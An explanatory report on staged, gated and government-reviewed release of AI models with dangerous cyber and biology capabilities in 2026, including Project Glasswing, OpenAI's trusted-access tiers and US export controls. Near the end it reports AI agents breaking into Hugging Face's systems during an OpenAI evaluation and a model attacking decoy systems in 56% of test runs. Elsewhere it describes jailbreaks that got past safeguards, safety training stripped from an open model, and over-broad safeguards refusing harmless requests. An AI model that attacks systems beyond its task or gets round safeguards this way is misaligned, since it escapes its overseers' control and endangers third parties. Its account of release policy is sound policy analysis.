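# Staged and gated release of dangerously capable AI models and its effects on competing developers

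## What are staged release, gated access and pre-release notice?

Staged release, gated access and pre-release notice are ways of controlling how a new AI model reaches its users. In a staged release, the developer makes the model available to progressively wider groups. Under gated access, only vetted users can use the model, or they can use it with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Pre-release notice means telling a government about a model, or giving the government access to it, before release. Developers mostly reserve these measures for models with a dangerous capability, meaning an ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, that could cause severe harm if someone misused it.

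Each of these measures can delay a developer or lose it customers while rivals keep selling. Lawmakers and companies now argue over whether requiring capable models to be announced and restricted before release hurts careful developers more than their less responsible rivals. Here, a careful developer is one that tests for dangerous capabilities, reports what it finds and restricts access before any rule requires it to. A less responsible one releases a comparable model with less testing, disclosure or restriction. These labels describe releases better than companies, because a company can be careful with one model and lax with the next.

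Both kinds of conduct can exist side by side because developers share no common standard. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) pointed out that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another thinks too dangerous to publish. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described unpublished White House review rules that the big companies had read and most open-source developers had not. On that account, smaller developers bear more of the burden, however they behave.

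### History, 2019 to 2023

GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI released in four sizes during 2019, was the first well-known staged release. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version with 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, says the intervals gave time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. Four outside institutions used the time to study disinformation, extremist misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though some, including the company Hugging Face, chose to withhold their own large models. Larger models already existed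 elsewhere when the last version appeared, but OpenAI had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

GPT-2 ended up as a file that anyone could copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed letting people use a model over the internet without giving them the file. This requires controls on who may use the model and for what, and further controls that stop users from escaping those limits by retraining or rebuilding the model. Withholding part of the file does not achieve this. Microsoft researchers had published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged the releases of 2018 to 2022 on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open.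 The scale mixes the timing of a release with the kind of access it gives, so GPT-2 is classed as "staged" although anyone could download it by 2023.

### What the developer can still control

A developer has four main options for releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. They differ in what the developer can observe and what it can withdraw after release.

| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can revoke |
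|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | All use on its own systems | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Hosted access for vetted partners | Named people or organisations | Requests, each tied to a known user | One partner's access, or the whole model |
| Public hosted access with safeguards | Anyone who opens an account | Requests, with less certainty about who sends them | Accounts, single features, or the whole model |
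| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough computing hardware | Nothing on copies that others run | Nothing that others have already downloaded |

The last row differs most from the others. A host can watch for abuse, limit how many requests a user sends, tighten the safeguards or retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, observed that a developer can do none of this to a copy that somebody has downloaded. The trained parameters, or weights, are all a user needs to run the model and to alter it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original is therefore little evidence of how safe later altered versions are. A licence that forbids some uses adds only modest protection, since the developer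 has no technical means of enforcing it.

Open weights let outsiders audit a model, adapt it to neglected languages and run it without sending private data to a supplier. Gated access removes these benefits. Toh and Jain acknowledge them and would keep weights open for less capable systems.

Hosted access can also be abused. Partners can share passwords or screens, as Solaiman noted, and attackers can sometimes defeat safeguards with cleverly written requests, but the host can respond once it notices. Gating a download gives the developer much less control. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

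### Timing, audience and notice

People confuse staging, gating and notice partly because one launch can combine all three. Staging means releasing a model on a schedule. GPT-2 came out one size at a time, and anyone could download each size on the day it was released. Only the four research partners, who worked with the full-size model before its release, had gated access.

Gated access limits who can use a model, and the limit may have no end date. A developer could serve a model to the security teams of power companies for years and never open it to anyone else. Solaiman treated whether to gate a model as a separate choice from how to deliver it. A developer can gate either a hosted model or a downloadable one, or leave it public, though gating a download is less reliable.

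Pre-release notice informs a government about a model but does not itself restrict who can use it. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argues that knowing when a model will be ready lets outside evaluators plan their tests and governments prepare cyber defences or police responses. Notice may come with a required waiting period before release, and it is this wait that can slow the developer. A month's wait delays the launch by a month if notice is sent on the day the model is finished, but might delay nothing if notice is sent months earlier, during training.

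Governments can combine staged release with gated access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer.

### How notice differs from licensing

Under licensing, a developer needs a government's permission to release a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes licensing as legal clearance of a product, like aircraft certification or drug approval, and considers three points at which a government could require it: before training, before the release of weights, and before the developer opens access through an API. If the government never responds, a developer may still release the model under a notice rule once the waiting period ends, but not under licensing.

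The distinction matters politically in the United States, where Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government early access and disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part in a voluntary scheme. Only the careful developers who volunteer would then wait before releasing their models.

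Notice can also grow into licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path in which companies first tell the government about planned training runs. Regulators later ask for a structured argument that the run is safe, and in time they might require advance approval, as they do for rocket launches. The paper argues that sharing a risk assessment would add no significant burden, because companies already make one when they plan a large run. That is plausible for developers that do, but any that have skipped this work would have to start it, so the paperwork alone should burden less responsible developers more. The argument that careful developers lose out therefore has to rest mainly on delay and lost customers.

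### Dual use and the head start for defenders

A technology is dual-use if the same ability serves both benign and harmful ends. Finding software vulnerabilities is an almost pure example. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never allowed, such as reading other people's files. A capable model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests those guesses and returns a report, often with a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The software's maker needs the report to write a patch, but a criminal can use it to attack everyone who has not yet installed the patch.

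Because the two readers ask for the same thing, a developer can't separate them by filtering subject matter, but it can gate access according to who they are. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was a primary reason Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026.

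Refusing everyone access would hurt defenders too, though it would be simpler. Attackers may steal a model, build their own or use open-weight models that are only slightly less capable than the best ones, while a hospital or a small software firm has to wait. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls the result an "offensive overhang" and recommends differential access, which means shaping who gets a capability so that defenders have an advantage over attackers. It proposes promoting low-risk tools to everyone, managing access to riskier ones and denying access to the most dangerous by default, with exceptions for some defenders.

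The main argument for gated access is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced its programme for selected partners, argued that such capabilities would soon spread to less careful actors, and that defenders should repair important software before then. The argument fits software unusually well. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that a model that finds flaws at scale also helps to patch them at scale, and that other dangers may need a different response. Help with designing a pathogen, for instance, does not provide a similarly quick defence against it. Even with software, organisations have long taken weeks or months to install the patches they receive.

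Early evidence suggests that the head start is real. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared firms in Anthropic's programme with Chinese technology firms that could not join. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Anthropic chose the participants, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, so factors other than access may explain some of the difference. Mosk could see when a firm issued a fix but not whether its customers installed it.

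How long the head start lasts is partly outside the developer's control. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, set out the condition in a mathematical model of release. Let $T_P$ be the time the chosen defenders need to put protection in place, $T_S$ the time until capable attackers obtain an adequate substitute, and $\tau$ the planned length of the gate. The gate delivers an exclusive head start only if

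$$T_P < \min\{T_S, \tau\}.$$

Commey treats both waiting times as random, with constant rates: $\mu$ for the defenders' deployment and $\lambda$ for the attackers' substitute. The probability of success is then

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

Suppose defenders need three months on average ($\mu = 4$ per year) and the gate lasts six months. Under Commey's baseline, attackers get a substitute after a little over a year on average ($\lambda = 0.95$), and defenders get their head start about 74% of the time. If the substitute arrives after three months on average instead, the figure drops to 49%. Doubling the gate to a year raises the 74% to 80%, but the 49% only to 50%.

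Attackers can get a substitute for a gated model when a competitor releases one. Catch-up time, the time between one developer reaching a capability and a rival offering the same, therefore matters to both defenders and the developer. It helps determine how long the defenders' head start can last. It also determines how soon a developer that is still waiting begins to lose customers. When rivals catch up quickly, extending gated access loses the developer more customers and gives defenders almost no extra time.

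## How do developers gate their most dangerous models themselves?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and opened it only to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing. The company chose this restriction itself, although it was already discussing the model with US officials. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, not from training on security tasks. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quoted an internal Anthropic test in which the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

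### Project Glasswing

Eleven organisations joined at the launch: the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Google sells competing AI models, so Anthropic did not exclude every rival, but OpenAI was not on the list.

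Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to test their defences with simulated attacks. Anthropic asked them to share what they learned as far as they could, and it promised a public report within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, though that figure probably overstates what the programme cost Anthropic, because the credits are for its own service. After the credits, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

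On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By then, the first partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Many of the new members worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before starting. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

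Even so, only about 200 organisations and researchers had access, although Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would probably need such tools. It expected rivals to have similar models within a year. Choosing who got access also gave Anthropic influence over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models.

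### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model as two products with different safeguards. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members. Fable uses separate AI systems called classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones.

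Anthropic diverted no requests in more than 95% of early Fable sessions, but it at first diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones. It said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner, and it later narrowed the biology ones.

It is hard to tell from outside what standard a developer's safeguards must meet before general release. In April Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release such capabilities to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. One week later it judged its own safeguards strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that access had expanded from a handful of organisations to the public in less than three months.

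A US export-control order then took both products offline for a time. Anthropic has kept the split since. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a public Fable 5.1 and a Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and the gap comes from tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that flagged cyber requests now usually go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

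A customer who never touches these subjects therefore gets the same product for the same price with or without the gating. Anthropic can restrict the dangerous part and still sell to nearly everyone, and it mainly risks losing customers who work in security and the life sciences. This weakens the argument that a careful developer must lose its market by gating.

### From chosen partners to applicants

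*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background, so that more defenders can benefit from the model without direct access to it. A company submits its code to one of these products, Claude Security, and gets back a list of flaws with suggested patches, but it can't instruct Mythos to write an exploit. Other security companies are building Mythos into their own tools on the same principle. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

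On 6 October it opened Mythos to applicants through an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
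| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires devices under the organisation's control, login methods that resist phishing and background checks on staff. Applicants must also show that they do security work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs two testers with certificates in offensive security and a business registration at least a year old, so a new firm may have to wait. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Security firms need separate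 approval to use the models on a customer's behalf.

Every tier includes Mythos, but the safeguards differ. Six months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, an independent researcher with a paid account could apply for its successor and expect an answer within two days. Approval could be faster under the earlier version of the programme, which covered less capable models. A researcher writing for the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon.

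### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI relied on applications from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, with $10 million in credits for defenders. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), users who verified their identity got fewer refusals, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could request an invitation.

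A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI expanded its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals could verify their identity online, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this wider access with the roughly 40 organisations that had Mythos Preview. The contrast is weaker for GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI's most permissive model, which went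 first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with one publicly known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. With trusted access, the same model wrote a demonstration exploit and tested it on a practice server, but refused to try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber did try it on a live target. OpenAI did not design this first cyber version to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, so the top tier mainly gives users a model that refuses fewer requests.

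In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that OpenAI runs around its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has extra training in finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

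| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters makes little difference for these requests, because the model's own training still leads it to refuse them. Based on the third row, even researchers whom OpenAI had already vetted could expect the earlier cyber model to refuse more than two in five such requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading companies' models.

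With its next model, OpenAI slowed down as well as restricting access. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, requires stronger safeguards before development of such a model continues at full speed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the critical level, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it to the public on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections. Access for advanced cyber work was to start with a small group of testers and extend to Daybreak Blue later.

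#### Biology

OpenAI built a separate gate for its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, which launched in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States, including Amgen and Moderna. One test result shows why OpenAI was cautious. When the model predicted what unpublished RNA sequences would do, the best of its ten attempts beat more than 95% of human experts' past scores. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data, because models trained on it might help someone design a pathogen.

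OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets access conditions for organisations rather than individual users. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and keep the model within a secure group of approved staff. In September, OpenAI extended access to eligible organisations worldwide.

OpenAI now offers its Rosalind models in two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the older Rosalind 5.5 model under stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier biology and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that an organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research access. Neither tier lets a customer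 build the model into a product for outsiders.

### Google and Moonshot

Google also limited access to a leading model in October 2026. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index while only selected users could access it (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). However, developers also limit early access because they lack computing capacity or want feedback from a few customers. Anthropic, for instance, planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks because it was unsure it could meet demand. Without a safety reason for the restriction, Carbon's limited release is weak evidence of caution about a dangerous capability.

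Moonshot, a Chinese developer, planned to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not rely on identity checks or on filters around the model. Instead, it removed cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

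The removal made the model fail about twice as many of the tasks. But it undid only a small part of the gain over the previous model, and it weakened the model for defenders as well as attackers. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in. Moonshot took more care than a developer that publishes its weights unchanged, and it kept its product open to every customer. This approach puts a developer at less of a competitive disadvantage than a gate would, but it leaves much more of the capability in public hands.

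### Promote, manage or deny access

The differential access framework, published in 2025, gives a way to compare these choices. A developer assesses what its model can do in cyberspace, sets a defensive goal, and then considers which defenders could use the model securely and how much everybody else depends on those defenders. Based on the answers, it *promotes* access, *manages* it through identity checks and controls on each user, or *denies* it by default and admits a few defenders after rigorous vetting.

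| Programme | Closest approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing at launch | Deny by default | Anthropic picked about 50 organisations |
| Fable | Promote in general, deny for flagged subjects | Anyone can use it, but a weaker model answers flagged requests |
| Cyber Verification Program | Manage | Applicants get access according to identity and work; the Specialized tier comes close to deny by default |
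| Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak | Manage | Verification unlocks more permissive versions |
| GPT-Rosalind | Manage | OpenAI reviews each organisation and its controls |
| Astra's advanced cyber capabilities at launch | Deny by default | A small group of testers goes first |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Uncertain | Selected users need not be selected defenders |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Promote | Anyone can download it, after a reduction in capability |

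The framework is about cybersecurity, so GPT-Rosalind fits it only loosely, though the method of control is much the same. It also assumes developers will mix approaches, as Anthropic did with a single model. Under the framework, developers deny, manage or promote a particular use by a particular person.

In the framework, access normally narrows as models grow more capable, but Anthropic and OpenAI widened access within months while their models improved. Better safeguards can justify wider access because they reduce what an unvetted user can get out of a model, but competition also pushes developers to widen it.

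The framework is hardest to apply to defenders that are important but weak. A small hospital may need help more than a large software company does, but be unable to keep a dangerous model secure. Glasswing's security requirements favour the software company. Products such as Claude Security, which return only a patch, seem a more promising way to help the hospital.

### How well the gates have held

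Fable 5's safeguards have done well in tests, most of which Anthropic ran or commissioned. More than 1,000 hours of attempts in a public bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across many different requests. One outside partner sent harmful cyber requests, some of them disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and the model complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did make progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks. It tries to make them slow and costly enough to catch, and by default keeps the traffic of its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

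OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account monitoring would have to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

Vetting can fail even if the classifiers work. People have reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos, which no classifier on the public model could have prevented. A developer can shut out people who reach a model through its own service, but it cannot do so if they have stolen the weights. Anthropic also revealed the model's existence before the launch when a draft announcement leaked through human error and a badly configured website system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. This was far less serious than leaking the model itself, but it was awkward for a company that asks others to trust its security.

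In OpenAI's worst failure, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations. Restricting customer access doesn't protect against this, because it happens during internal use. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. It then built a test with decoy targets to find out whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs. OpenAI recorded no such attempts by Astra.

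### Is gating a form of publicity?

Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's launch with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both, even if the caution may be justified. On this view, a company whose model is ahead of its competitors' loses little by waiting and gains attention while it prepares a commercial version, which is consistent with the quick arrival of Fable.

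Willison agreed that such warnings generate publicity but thought this one was justified. He relied on people with nothing to sell. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, had said that AI-written security reports had recently changed from obvious rubbish to real findings. Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was spending hours a day on such reports. Willison also found the recent patch for one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and confirmed that the patched code was 27 years old.

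This is good evidence that AI had become dangerous in the wrong hands. It is weaker evidence for withholding Mythos, because the flood of reports the maintainers described began before Anthropic announced the model. If existing tools could produce those reports, restricting Mythos withheld only the capabilities it added to theirs. The Firefox experiment suggests that those added capabilities were large, though the figures are Anthropic's own. Mosk's finding that attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws disclosed by Glasswing firms suggests the same, though Anthropic chose those firms, which may have affected the result.

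OpenAI's conduct also bears on the charge that gating is a marketing tactic. AppSec Santa quotes a TechCrunch headline mocking the company for restricting its own cyber model after criticising Anthropic for doing the same. OpenAI could have won customers by offering wider access, yet it too restricted its most permissive model. It might have been copying a successful marketing tactic, but that explains the later delay to Astra less well. A developer that pauses training runs loses time to its rivals, and OpenAI could have had the headlines without doing so.

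## How has the United States government shaped releases since June 2026?

On 21 May 2026, President Donald Trump postponed signing an executive order on government review of powerful new AI models. He had entered office promising to free the industry from federal constraints. But by early May, White House officials were preparing to act as gatekeepers for the most capable models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Axios linked the change to the cyber capabilities of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

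The postponed draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, but accounts differ on whether the review was voluntary. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) describes it as voluntary and reports that the signed order cut it to 30 days. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that officials had fought for weeks over how mandatory the programme should be. Some officials may have wanted a compulsory review and failed to get it into the draft. The 90-day review was probably voluntary, because Semafor's account is more specific about the text.

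### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary procedure for models that reach the test's threshold.

The test is a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. Officials may share results with developers, but a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks. Because the benchmark measures only cyber skill, the order would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but could not break into a computer.

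Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property during that time. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, and these partners get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

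The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, and the order doesn't specify how long must pass between their access and the public's. A developer could follow the procedure in full and release its model to everyone one day or three months after the partners get it. Thirty days is also a maximum, and the developer can run its own final tests during that time.

The order sets no penalty for developers that do not participate. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause gives developers limited protection because it restricts only what officials can do under section 3, leaving any power they hold under another law. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue based on the clause alone.

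Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Anthropic and OpenAI had little new to accept because, as the Congressional Research Service noted, they already had agreements to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before and after release. A company without such an agreement would gain closer contact with the security agencies but could expect more probing questions about its model's design, its training data and the results of its simulated attacks.

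### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Export controls normally keep sensitive goods and know-how from reaching foreigners. This directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

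The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes. An official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the reason for the directive therefore comes from Anthropic. Its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complained that the letter cited national security without giving details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

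Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

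If those tests are right, attackers could get elsewhere almost everything the controls took away. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had much to gain from the result, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials may have had a better reason for the controls than the Amazon report alone suggests, since a method that works on a minor task could be the first sign of one that works on dangerous tasks, but they did not make that argument in public.

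#### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter dated 26 June, allowed Anthropic to release it to "certain trusted partners". These were a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The letter left the restrictions on Fable in place. Releasing Mythos first makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could reach the capability, because Mythos went to known organisations and Fable to anyone with an account.

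The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, lists three conditions from a second letter by Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

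Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it made Fable refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised engineers and computing power to help the testers. Much of this resembles what Executive Order 14409 invites every developer to do voluntarily. Anthropic had been working with the government on such testing for nearly two years, but it now did so under the threat of renewed controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

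The episode exposed a gap in the government's approach, because no agreed measure existed of how bad a jailbreak must be before officials step in. Anthropic proposed to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

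By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to draft the full framework.

Anthropic accepted that the government could have the power to block releases, but wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that the June directive recalled a product available to hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow jailbreak. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

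The directive also shows that testing a model with the government before release does not guarantee a developer protection from later government action. US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups had all helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but the Commerce Department still acted three days after release.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

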